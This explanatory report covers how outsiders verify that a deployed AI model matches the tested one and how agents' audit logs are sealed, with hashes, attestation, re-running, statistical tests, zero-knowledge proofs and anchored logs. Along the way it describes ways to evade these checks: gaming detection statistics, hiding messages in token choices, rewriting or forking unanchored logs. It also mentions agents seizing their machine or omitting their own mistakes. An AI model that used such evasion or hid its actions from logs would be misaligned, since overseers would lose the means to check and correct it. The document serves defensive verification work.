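A hash check shows only whether the weights are intact at the time of the check. A developer could install altered weights on Tuesday and restore the originals on Friday, and the root hash would still match on Saturday. One remedy is to check the hash whenever the model loads. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing so just before the weights move from disk into memory.

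The weights are still vulnerable between the check and their use. The CPU usually computes the hash before the data travel to the GPU, and Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker can interfere with the data on the way.

Operating systems can close part of this gap by checking each piece of a file as the computer reads it. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a feature that builds a Merkle tree for a file, makes the file read-only and compares every later read with the tree. If the data have changed, the read fails. This goes beyond tamper evidence, since the altered block never reaches the model. The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) uses a related Linux feature because the hardware report on its protected machines covers only what was there at startup, and the weights load later. (How an outsider can confirm that the machine really ran the check is a matter of attestation.)

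Once the weights are in memory, the files on disk may no longer match what the model is using. A hardware fault or an attacker who controls the machine could change the copy in memory while the files still matched the root. Restarting the model would reload the good files and erase the evidence. Gan and Ghodsi hash the weights after they reach GPU memory, which detects changes made on the way there, but they assume that the attacker acts before that point.

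Spoczynski and Melara propose checking the weights repeatedly while the model is in service, and one of their sample commands does so every 30 seconds. An attacker who changes the weights and restores them between two checks can escape detection. A compromised machine running the check could also report a false result, because in 2025 their framework didn't yet have the hardware support to prevent this.

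### Models that keep learning

Some models update their own weights while in service, so a single root would be out of date after the first update. Nagaraj proposes a chain instead. The first entry is the hash of the tested weights. Each later entry is

h(t) = Hash( W(t), h(t−1), Hash(B(t)) )

where W(t) stands for the weights after update t, h(t−1) for the previous entry, and B(t) for the batch of data that the model learned from. If the company later substitutes a different version 12, entry 12 changes, and so does every entry after it. A regulator who has a copy of the latest entry can therefore detect a rewritten history.

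To recompute the chain, the regulator needs the weights of every version, and Nagaraj accepts that storing them all is infeasible. Replacing the weights in the formula with each version's Merkle root would help. The company could then keep all the roots, at 32 bytes each, and the full weights of only a few versions. The regulator could check that those versions belong in the chain without having the others. Hashing would also take less computation when an update changes only part of the model, because the company would need to rehash only the changed blocks and the branches above them.

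The chain records that the model changed, but an adapting model is supposed to change. To find out whether it has changed too much, Nagaraj compares its answers to a fixed set of questions before and after each update and adds up the differences. When the total since the last report passes a limit, the company has to send the regulator a new report. Nagaraj cautions that this total measures cumulative change, not how far the model has moved from the tested version. Halving the size of a small update cuts its contribution to about a quarter, so a company could keep the total down by splitting one change into many smaller ones.

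The monitoring also has a blind spot because, as Nagaraj proves, comparing answers at any finite sensitivity misses some small changes to the weights. The proof doesn't establish the size of this blind spot. A hash would detect these small changes, but only if the company records the update in the chain. A company that must take its model out of service for review after every major update has a reason to leave some out. Nagaraj therefore recommends that regulators also inspect the model directly from time to time.

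## Proving which model is answering

The hospital can't tell which model produced the answer on a doctor's screen by checking the files on disk. A developer could keep the tested weights on one server, pass every hash check, and send the hospital's questions to a cheaper model on another.

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick but advertised the model with a test score from a different version. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and users soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

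By April 8, LMArena had said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, and several older models beat it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

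A valid signature on the public Maverick files wouldn't have helped, because the ranked answers came from different files. LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that gets a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ, but the policy doesn't specify how Arena would detect a difference.

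Even an honest company may change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). OpenAI also attached a code to some answers, which it said identified the system behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six model names a total of 69,600 times over two months. Even the steadiest model, a version dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so many of the changes may reflect new servers or software rather than new weights. Either way, an outsider can't use the code to confirm that a model is still the one somebody tested.

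The hospital could get better evidence from special hardware, from re-running some of the answers, from statistical tests, or from a mathematical proof.

### Evidence from the hardware

A **trusted execution environment** is a part of a processor meant to prevent anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or changing its contents. The processor encrypts the memory, so the operating system and the cloud company's software can't read it. **Remote attestation** is a signed statement by the hardware about which software it has loaded.

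To extend the statement to the weights, which load after startup, Tinfoil puts their Merkle root into the machine's startup settings. Combined with the general procedure in Bicakci (2026), *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the method works like this:

1. The hosting company packs the weights into a read-only disk image and publishes the root. If the model is public, anyone can repeat this step and compare roots.
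2. The protected machine starts up with the root in its settings. The processor hashes the startup software together with the settings. The result is called the measurement.
3. The hospital's software sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report that contains the measurement and the number.
4. The hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement is on its approved list, and that the random number is the one it sent. The last check rules out an old report.
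5. As the model loads, the operating system checks every block against the root.
6. The protected machine signs each answer with a key that the report vouches for.

Without step 6, a developer could show the hospital a report from one machine and send it answers from another.

Tinfoil, which sells this service, measured about 80% longer loading times on fast drives. Once loaded, the model runs at full speed because the disk check is no longer involved. Setting up the system is harder than running it. Ristea and Mavroudis write that attestation at commercial scale needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. That may be a little too pessimistic. Tinfoil has tried its packaging on models of up to 554 GB, and Bicakci points to a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected machine and publishes the approved versions of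 the model, the software and the system prompt.

The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has physically attacked the chip. It also has to trust whoever reviewed the software, because a measurement is only a hash, which identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. The approved program could contain a line that forwards difficult questions to another model, and the hardware would still correctly report that the approved program had loaded.

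Even if the developer keeps the weights secret, the hospital can use the root to check whether the model is the same one as last month. To check whether it is also the tested model, the hospital needs the root from the test.

**Attested audits** can supply it. Bicakci describes research in which the safety test itself runs inside a trusted execution environment. Outsiders can then verify which model took the test, under what conditions, and that nobody changed the results, without having to trust the auditor's computers or staff. Bicakci adapts the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals but wants to keep its scoring rules secret. Each evaluation produces a signed and timestamped bundle that contains:

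- a hash of the proposal as the applicant submitted it
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- the measurement of the model and the scoring rules
- the model's output

A safety test could produce a similar bundle, with test questions in place of the proposal. The hospital would then compare the root in that bundle with the root in the live service's report. The overall measurements would probably differ, because a test and a live service run different software. The claim that the deployed weights are the tested weights would then rest on two hardware attestations rather than on the developer's word. But Bicakci stresses that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", and it can't make up for a poor safety test.

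### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can rerun a random sample of the hospital's past questions and compare the answers. But even an honest provider's answers often won't match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

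Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens if it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling at the time. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but occasionally two words are almost equally likely and a tiny difference changes which one the model picks, which changes the rest of the answer.

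*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results that tolerates rounding differences, which would change a hash. After every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the provider saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large numbers least. A compact encoding fits them into 258 bytes. The auditor later runs the question and the finished answer through the trusted copy and compares the numbers. This takes a single pass, which is much faster than writing the answer token by token.

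The computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The provider fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far off. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model honestly on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When they secretly told the model always to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. The method made no errors in their experiments, which also included swapping one model for another. They expect it to have more trouble with small prompt edits, slight retraining, and rounding from 16 bits to 8.

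A more basic weakness is that a smaller model could generate the answer, and the larger model could then process it once to produce the right fingerprint. The fingerprint would show that the numbers match the text, but not that the larger model generated it.

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of words with a method called Token-DiFR. To pick the next token, a model gives every candidate a score. Common software then adds a random amount to each score and takes the candidate with the highest total:

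total = score + T × random amount

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The random amounts come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. This makes it possible to check a "random" choice:

1. The provider writes the answer using a seed that the auditor knows.
2. The auditor runs the question and answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which gives the scores at every position.
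3. The auditor adds the same random amounts and sees which token the trusted copy would have picked.
4. If the provider picked the same token, the auditor records a zero. Otherwise the auditor records how far the provider's token fell short of the highest total.
5. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest machines.

If the trusted copy computes a total of 9.31 for "aspirin" and 9.30 for "ibuprofen", rounding could easily explain why the provider's model wrote "ibuprofen". Rounding would probably not explain that choice if the totals differed by 3.

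Machines running the claimed model chose the same token as the trusted copy more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The altered models often picked the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, so most tokens gave no evidence of the change. For one of the three models, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when honest providers used different types of chip, but it could when the auditor's equipment matched the provider's.

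Any tolerance for rounding also leaves room to cheat. A provider might hide messages in its choice among nearly tied words, or run unreported work on the same chips. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors don't need the tolerance, because most of the apparent randomness is predictable. Results matched to the last bit when Cankaya used the same type of chip, software, number format, batch size, and way of dividing the model among chips. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions were some routines for rounded models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

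Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running, so the provider needs to record only one extra number per step, the batch size. The auditor can then require an exact match. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's calculations bit for bit on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a model with 4 billion parameters. With such a program, the auditor wouldn't need the provider's type of chip.

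Another solution is software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a 2025 version that reduced throughput by about 20%, and a more recent one that the Chinese developer DeepSeek says has minimal overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted such software. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system with computer-checked proofs that batching and scheduling don't affect the order of the arithmetic. Exact re-running therefore looks much more practical than it did in 2025, at least where the auditor knows the provider's set-up.

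All these methods require the weights, which the hospital doesn't have if the model is secret, so it would need an auditor whom the developer trusts with a copy. The hospital should also give the auditor the answers to check, taken from its own records, because the developer could supply genuine answers that the hospital never received.

### Testing from outside

The users who missed the emojis in 2025 were running an informal test through the public interface. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a formal one for a provider that answers most requests honestly and sends the rest to a cheaper model. Such a provider is hard to catch because honest providers also differ in their temperature and other settings. The test has five steps:

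1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect the answers.
2. Use a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
3. Turn this into a standard score for each answer: z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
4. Find the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall. This absorbs most differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
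5. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce. The limit was between five and eight out of 200.

A test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. That is low for a single test, but at a rate of 6.9%, a hospital that ran the test every day could get about two false alarms a month.

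To measure how often the test catches cheats, they mixed in answers from other models. These are the detection rates when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and another model wrote about 20 of the 200 answers:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
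| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the fourth row to 62% and 93%. It didn't help with long answers from the developer's platform, which the test detected at most 7% of the time, even when they made up a quarter of the total. This gap is worrying for the hospital because an older release from the same developer is one of the more likely substitutes.

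The test also rarely detects rounding. With short answers, it raised an alarm at most 1.3% of the time for services that run 4-bit versions. When a service added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of runs with short answers and 99% with long ones. Two earlier tests did worse. With 200 requests, short answers and comparable protection against false alarms, neither ever detected a model that wrote 10% of the answers.

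API-TAIL needs the weights too, but some cruder tests don't. Ristea and Mavroudis mention one that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy by asking eight special questions. Such a test is better at telling models apart than at detecting a small change in one model. A provider who recognizes the questions can also prepare for them. API-TAIL's ordinary prompts are harder to recognize, but a provider can game statistics in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues fooled a simpler test, based on the average surprise, by adjusting the temperature of a rounded model until its average matched the original's.

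Despite these weaknesses, outside tests don't require the provider to cooperate or even know about them. Brundage and colleagues recommend using a model's public interface to monitor its behavior continuously and automatically, as a supplement to deeper periodic audits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A **zero-knowledge proof** can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the tested weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the hospital's question. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment. It has to trust the cryptography, but not a chip manufacturer or an auditor.

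Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and there is a simple way to check the result without repeating the calculation. Suppose a developer claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The hospital picks a random column of numbers, r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, computing the product the standard way takes 512 billion multiplications, while the check takes 192 million. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, along with cryptography that hides A and B.

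Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, called zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, though Ong and colleagues describe these figures as the times for producing and checking a proof. If every token needed a separate 803-second proof, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove.

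*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, apparently the largest so far, by proving only a random part of the calculation. The developer seals the whole calculation in 163 chunks and then proves five of them. These are the times for what appears to be the largest model:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Load the model and commit to its weights (once) | 5.4 hours |
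| Run the model in whole-number arithmetic | 13.5 hours |
| Seal the 163 chunks and prove five | 21 minutes |
| Check the proof, without the weights | 46 seconds |

One answer takes about 14 hours in total. If the developer cheated in just one chunk, checking five chunks would catch it only about 3% of the time. The slowest step is running the model, because the method requires whole-number arithmetic instead of the usual kind. The proof therefore applies to a rounded version of the model, so the safety tests should use the same version. A proof that the hospital can check without the weights might still leak something about them, so it isn't necessarily zero-knowledge.

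The developer could also prove only some of its answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and demands proofs only after receiving the answers. The developer then proves how far its answers are from those of the claimed model, because rounding makes it infeasible to prove that it ran the model exactly. Over many requests, these distances reveal a substituted model. Proofs may therefore become practical for audits well before they are fast enough for every answer.

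### Before or after the answer

| Method | What a pass shows | Whom the hospital must trust | Who needs the weights | Cost or error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A protected machine loaded the approved software and weights | The chip manufacturer and whoever reviewed the software | Nobody outside the service | Loading takes about 80% longer in one design |
| Re-running | The sampled answers fit the trusted copy | The auditor | The auditor | About 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights, up to 5,000 for subtler changes |
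| Outside test | The answers are typical of the claimed model | Whoever runs the test | The tester, for the most sensitive tests | Under $0.16 per test, up to 6.9% false alarms, and some substitutes go unnoticed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the answer | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | Nobody outside the service | About 14 hours per answer for a large model, with 3% of the calculation proved |

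Outside tests and re-runs can detect a substituted model only after it has answered, and by then a doctor may have acted on the answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital could in principle ignore each answer until it had checked the proof, but a 14-hour wait is too long for most patients.

Attestation can block a substitute model before it answers. The hospital's software can require a valid report before it sends a question, and send nothing if the measurement isn't on the approved list.

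A second way is to withhold a decryption key. The owner of the weights stores them encrypted on the hosting company's disks and gives the key only to a machine whose report shows the approved software and root. Tinfoil offers this to customers with private models. If the hosting company changes the software, the measurement changes, so the machine doesn't get the key and can't read the weights.

This protects the developer from the hosting company, but it does less to protect the hospital from the developer. The developer has unencrypted copies of its own weights and can run any version it likes on an ordinary machine. However, it can't get a valid report for that machine, so the hospital is still protected if its software rejects answers without a valid report.

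## Sealing an audit log

Suppose a patient gets the wrong dose, and the hospital has good evidence that the model that answered was the one that had been tested. Investigators will want to know what the system did, and their main evidence is a log that the developer wrote. Many newer AI systems are **agents**, which carry out tasks by using other programs, so their logs must record sent emails and changed files as well as answers. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious tool used by the agent can overwrite.

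### A chain of entries

A **hash chain** can reveal edits to such a file. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, as in Nagaraj's chain of model versions:

h(n) = Hash( entry n, h(n−1) )

Here is a four-entry log from a medical assistant. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Assistant starts | none | 3fa1 |
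| 2 | 09:14 Engineer turns off the dose check | 3fa1 | 7c1e |
| 3 | 09:20 Assistant recommends 50 mg | 7c1e | b802 |
| 4 | 09:31 Engineer turns the dose check back on | b802 | 19d6 |

Now an employee changes entry 2 to "Engineer reviews the dose check". The investigators hash the new entry 2 and get e05b, but entry 3 still contains 7c1e, so they know that somebody has tampered with the log, and roughly where. If the employee also corrects the hash stored in entry 3, entry 3's own hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 4.

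Every program that writes or checks the log has to hash exactly the same bytes for a given entry. If two programs save the same entry with its fields in a different order, the hashes will differ even though nobody tampered with it. Log formats therefore prescribe a single way of writing each entry before hashing it.

Chaining log entries takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a free software library that records how an AI-assisted workflow reached a conclusion. Adding an entry takes about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries takes 1.2 seconds. In Nakrani's tests, the check detected all 2,000 random changes made to logs, divided equally among edits, deletions, insertions and swaps.

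The end of a hash chain is weaker than the rest. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. Their chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

### Why a chain needs an anchor

These tests leave out the easiest attack. An employee who controls the whole log can edit entry 2, then recompute its hash and every later one. Entry 2 gets e05b, entry 3 gets, say, 44f0, and entry 4 gets a93c, so all the links match again. Recomputing the hashes would take a few seconds for a log of 100,000 entries. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave can't detect this attack.

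Signatures on the entries wouldn't stop the developer, who can simply sign the new version.

The forgery changes the final hash from 19d6 to a93c. If the hospital wrote down 19d6 at the end of the day, it can reject the forged log. The hospital's copy of the hash is an anchor. Without an anchor, nobody can tell from the chain alone whether the party holding it has rewritten it.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that a log's final hash is enough to fix its whole history. Each hash is computed from the current entry and the previous hash. If two logs end in the same hash, their last entries and the hashes before them must also match, unless somebody has found two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for SHA-256. The same reasoning applies to each earlier entry, back to entry 1.

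The anchor has to be kept where the developer can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log in the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. The simplest arrangement is probably for the developer to sign the final hash and send it to the hospital every night. If the two end up in court, the hospital can use the signature to prove that the developer once vouched for a different log.

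Bindschaedler and colleagues compare this with other kinds of anchor:

| Anchor | What the parties rely on | What they must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash sent to the other party | The signer's key | How to recognize the key |
| Public log of hashes | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time | The authority | Which authority to use |
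| Public blockchain | The blockchain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | Nothing |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favor the blockchain for disputes between organizations that never agreed on a neutral party, though they reached this by argument and didn't test the other anchors. The hospital and the developer, however, have a contract and can name an anchor in it. Where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

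An anchor covers only the entries that came before it, so the developer can still rewrite anything newer. If the system writes one entry a second and the developer anchors every 100 entries, the developer has up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries at this interval would cost $6,885 in fees on the main Ethereum blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring every ten entries on the cheaper network would cost about $23 and shorten the window to ten seconds. Somebody has to notice when an anchor is late, because a developer could hold one back while it edited the log.

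An anchor can't restore a lost log either. Without the entries, the hash proves only that a log once existed, so the hospital or an auditor should keep a copy of them, encrypted if necessary.

### Erasing keys as the log grows

Between anchors, a log needs protection against an intruder who takes over the machine. Bellare and Yee (1997) and Schneier and Kelsey (1999) developed a method called **forward security**. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recent design for sealing the records of AI agents, builds on this tradition. The basic version works like this:

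1. Before the log starts, the logging program picks a random key, K1, and gives the auditor a copy.
2. The program hashes entry 1 together with K1 and stores the result beside the entry as a tag.
3. It computes K2 = Hash(K1) and erases K1.
4. It uses K2 for entry 2, replaces K2 with its hash, and continues in the same way.
5. The auditor later computes all the keys from K1 and checks every tag.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only K501, which is enough to write false entries from 501 onward. To alter entry 200, the intruder would need K200, and computing it from K501 would require reversing the hash procedure.

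The Time Trap, Johnston's anti-evidence seal, relies on the same principle, but it erases its key only when a sensor detects the intrusion, so it fails if the sensor fails. A forward-secure log needs no sensor because the program has already erased the old keys by the time an intruder arrives.

The method protects much less against the developer. Anyone who knows K1 can forge the entire log, and the developer or a dishonest auditor could have kept a copy when the program started. Forward security therefore suits a company that worries about hackers, or about an agent that takes control of its own machine halfway through a job. A hospital that doesn't trust the company needs an anchor. The two work well together, because forward security protects the entries written since the last anchor.

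Neither of them helps after the break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues stress that once an intruder has full control, nobody can rely on the new entries.

### Logs built as trees

Checking a single entry in a long chain is cumbersome. Suppose the investigators have an anchor for a log of a million entries and want to check entry 500,000. To follow the chain from there to the end, they need the hashes of the 500,000 later entries, or 16 MB, even if the chain is built so that they don't need the full text of those entries.

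Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 how to avoid this by arranging the log as a Merkle tree. The proof that an entry is in the log works like the proof for a block of weights. A tree with a million entries has 20 levels, so the proof contains up to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A log also grows, unlike a finished file of weights. The hospital wants to know that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. A **consistency proof** shows this without anyone resending the entries.

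For example, take a log that had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Write H(1–4) for the hash at the top of the branch that covers entries 1 to 4. The developer sends the hospital three hashes: H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The hospital then makes two calculations:

- Yesterday's root = Hash( H(1–4), H(5–6) )
- Today's root = Hash( H(1–4), Hash( H(5–6), H(7–8) ) )

The hospital kept yesterday's root, so it can check that H(1–4) and H(5–6) are the genuine hashes of the old entries. The same two hashes go into the second calculation. If its result matches today's root, the new log starts with the six old entries, unaltered.

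The saving is large for a log with a million entries:

| Check | Data needed with a chain | Data needed with a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 500,000 is in the log | 16 MB | Up to 640 bytes |
| The log extends yesterday's, with 10,000 new entries | 320 KB | Up to 672 bytes |

The Agent Flight Recorder combines the two structures. It chains the entries, builds a small tree over every 100 of them, and chains the roots of the trees:

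R(t) = Hash( M(t), R(t−1) )

Here M(t) is the root of the newest tree, and R(t) is the value sent to the anchor. If somebody deletes a batch of 100 entries, the next batch no longer links correctly to the one before it. The trees also revealed the edits to the last entry that the chain alone had missed, because the recorder had already stored that entry's hash in a tree. The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry and increased each entry from 272 to 512 bytes. The delay would be hard to notice because an agent's individual steps usually take much longer.

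A developer can use the same kind of log for its evaluation records by adding the hash of each record as soon as the test ends. Publishing a single root then commits the developer to every record in the log.

### Cut-off endings

If somebody removes entry 4 from the medical assistant's log, the other three entries still form an unbroken chain. An anchor reveals the removal only if somebody anchored the log after entry 4 was added. With Brian Kuan's free logging package, described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an outside party periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the stored number is four and the developer produces three entries, one is missing.

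Between anchors, a log can contain regular entries that record only that the system is still running. If these stop at 09:20, investigators can ask why. Forward-secure keys also help reveal deleted entries. If an intruder deletes entries 400 to 500 and lets the log continue, the next entry uses K501 where the auditor expects K400. To avoid that mismatch, the intruder would have to stop the log permanently at entry 399.

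Another remedy is a closing entry that gives the total number of entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which each agent session should end with such an entry. Because software sometimes crashes before writing one, the paper recommends that a monitoring program add a substitute marked "crash_recovery". Someone who cut off the end of a session could then blame the missing entries on a crash.

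### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest developer could also keep two logs, showing the hospital the one in which the dose check stayed on and the regulator the other. Each log grows consistently from day to day and passes every test on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions in a log. Their chains and trees detected none of the forks, but comparison with anchored roots detected all of them.

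**Certificate Transparency**, the best-known system of tree-shaped logs, faces the same problem. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's public key belongs to the bank. A false certificate helps a criminal pose as the bank. In 2013 Laurie, Langley and Kasper published a design for listing certificates in public logs:

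1. The certificate authority submits the certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The website presents the promise with its certificate, and major browsers reject certificates that lack one.
4. The operator regularly publishes a signed root that covers all the entries so far.
5. The bank, or a service that it pays, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that the bank never requested.

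The system is tamper-evident, not tamper-resistant. A certificate authority can still issue a false certificate, but using one without leaving a public record is hard. The weak point is the log's operator, who could show the victim's browser a tree that includes the false certificate and show the bank a tree that omits it.

Readers can detect this by comparing roots, since different logs have different roots, but a hospital and a regulator may never think to do so. An independent **witness** can compare roots for them. The witness stores the last root it signed. When the developer presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

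The number of signatures needed depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses, and the hospital and the regulator each require k signatures. Any two sets of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the two sets share at least three. An honest witness wouldn't sign two conflicting logs, so the developer would have to corrupt at least three witnesses to show the hospital and the regulator different logs. If only three signatures were required, it might have to corrupt just one.

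Witnesses receive only hashes, so the developer can keep the log confidential, but the witnesses can't check whether its entries are true. They also have to be independent because, as Help Net Security notes, a developer that runs its own witness proves nothing to its customers.

### Log formats for AI agents

Several people proposed sealed logs for AI agents in 2026. The designs differ mainly in what they do about the anchor:

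| Design | Seal | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Chain | None, left for future work |
| Agent Audit Trail | Chain, with optional signatures | Optional |
| Halo-record | Chain | Optional, through a separate witness |
| NovaFabric | Signature and Merkle tree | Timestamp from an outside authority |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Chain and Merkle trees | Public blockchain |

A buyer who is told that a product has "tamper-evident logs" should therefore ask who holds the anchor. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives buyers similar advice and describes an invented case in which an agent's signed chain passes every check. Because nobody outside the company holds a hash of it, the auditor can't rule out that the company rewrote the whole chain.

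Kuan's business plan also depends on the anchor, because the logging package is free and he intends to fund the work by running a witness service.

The Agent Audit Trail gives the most detail on what an entry should contain. Each entry identifies the agent, its software version, the type of action and the outcome, and states whether the program wrote it before or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif wants two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message or moving money. The first records the decision to allow the action, and the second records the result. An entry written only afterward can't show that anybody checked the action in advance.

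Sharif also recommends having a separate program write the log in more security-conscious settings, because an agent could leave out its own mistakes. He argues that such a program has no incentive to omit anything, but the company running it may have a strong one. So although a separate logger protects the company from its agent, the hospital still needs an anchor to protect itself from the company.

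Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, so the IETF's name in the document's heading is not an endorsement. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission, which means that no working group had adopted it. The August version expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

An IETF working group has an unfinished draft on the identity of AI agents, and Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The draft's minimum list of fields for these records includes the action but not details such as the recipient of an email, so an investigator might learn only that the agent sent an email.

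### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support logging but doesn't require anyone to seal the logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the logs must at least include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

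Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against editing. A plain file that the developer can rewrite at will seems to satisfy it.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system. In the example, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

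None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The dates now in force are:

- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices

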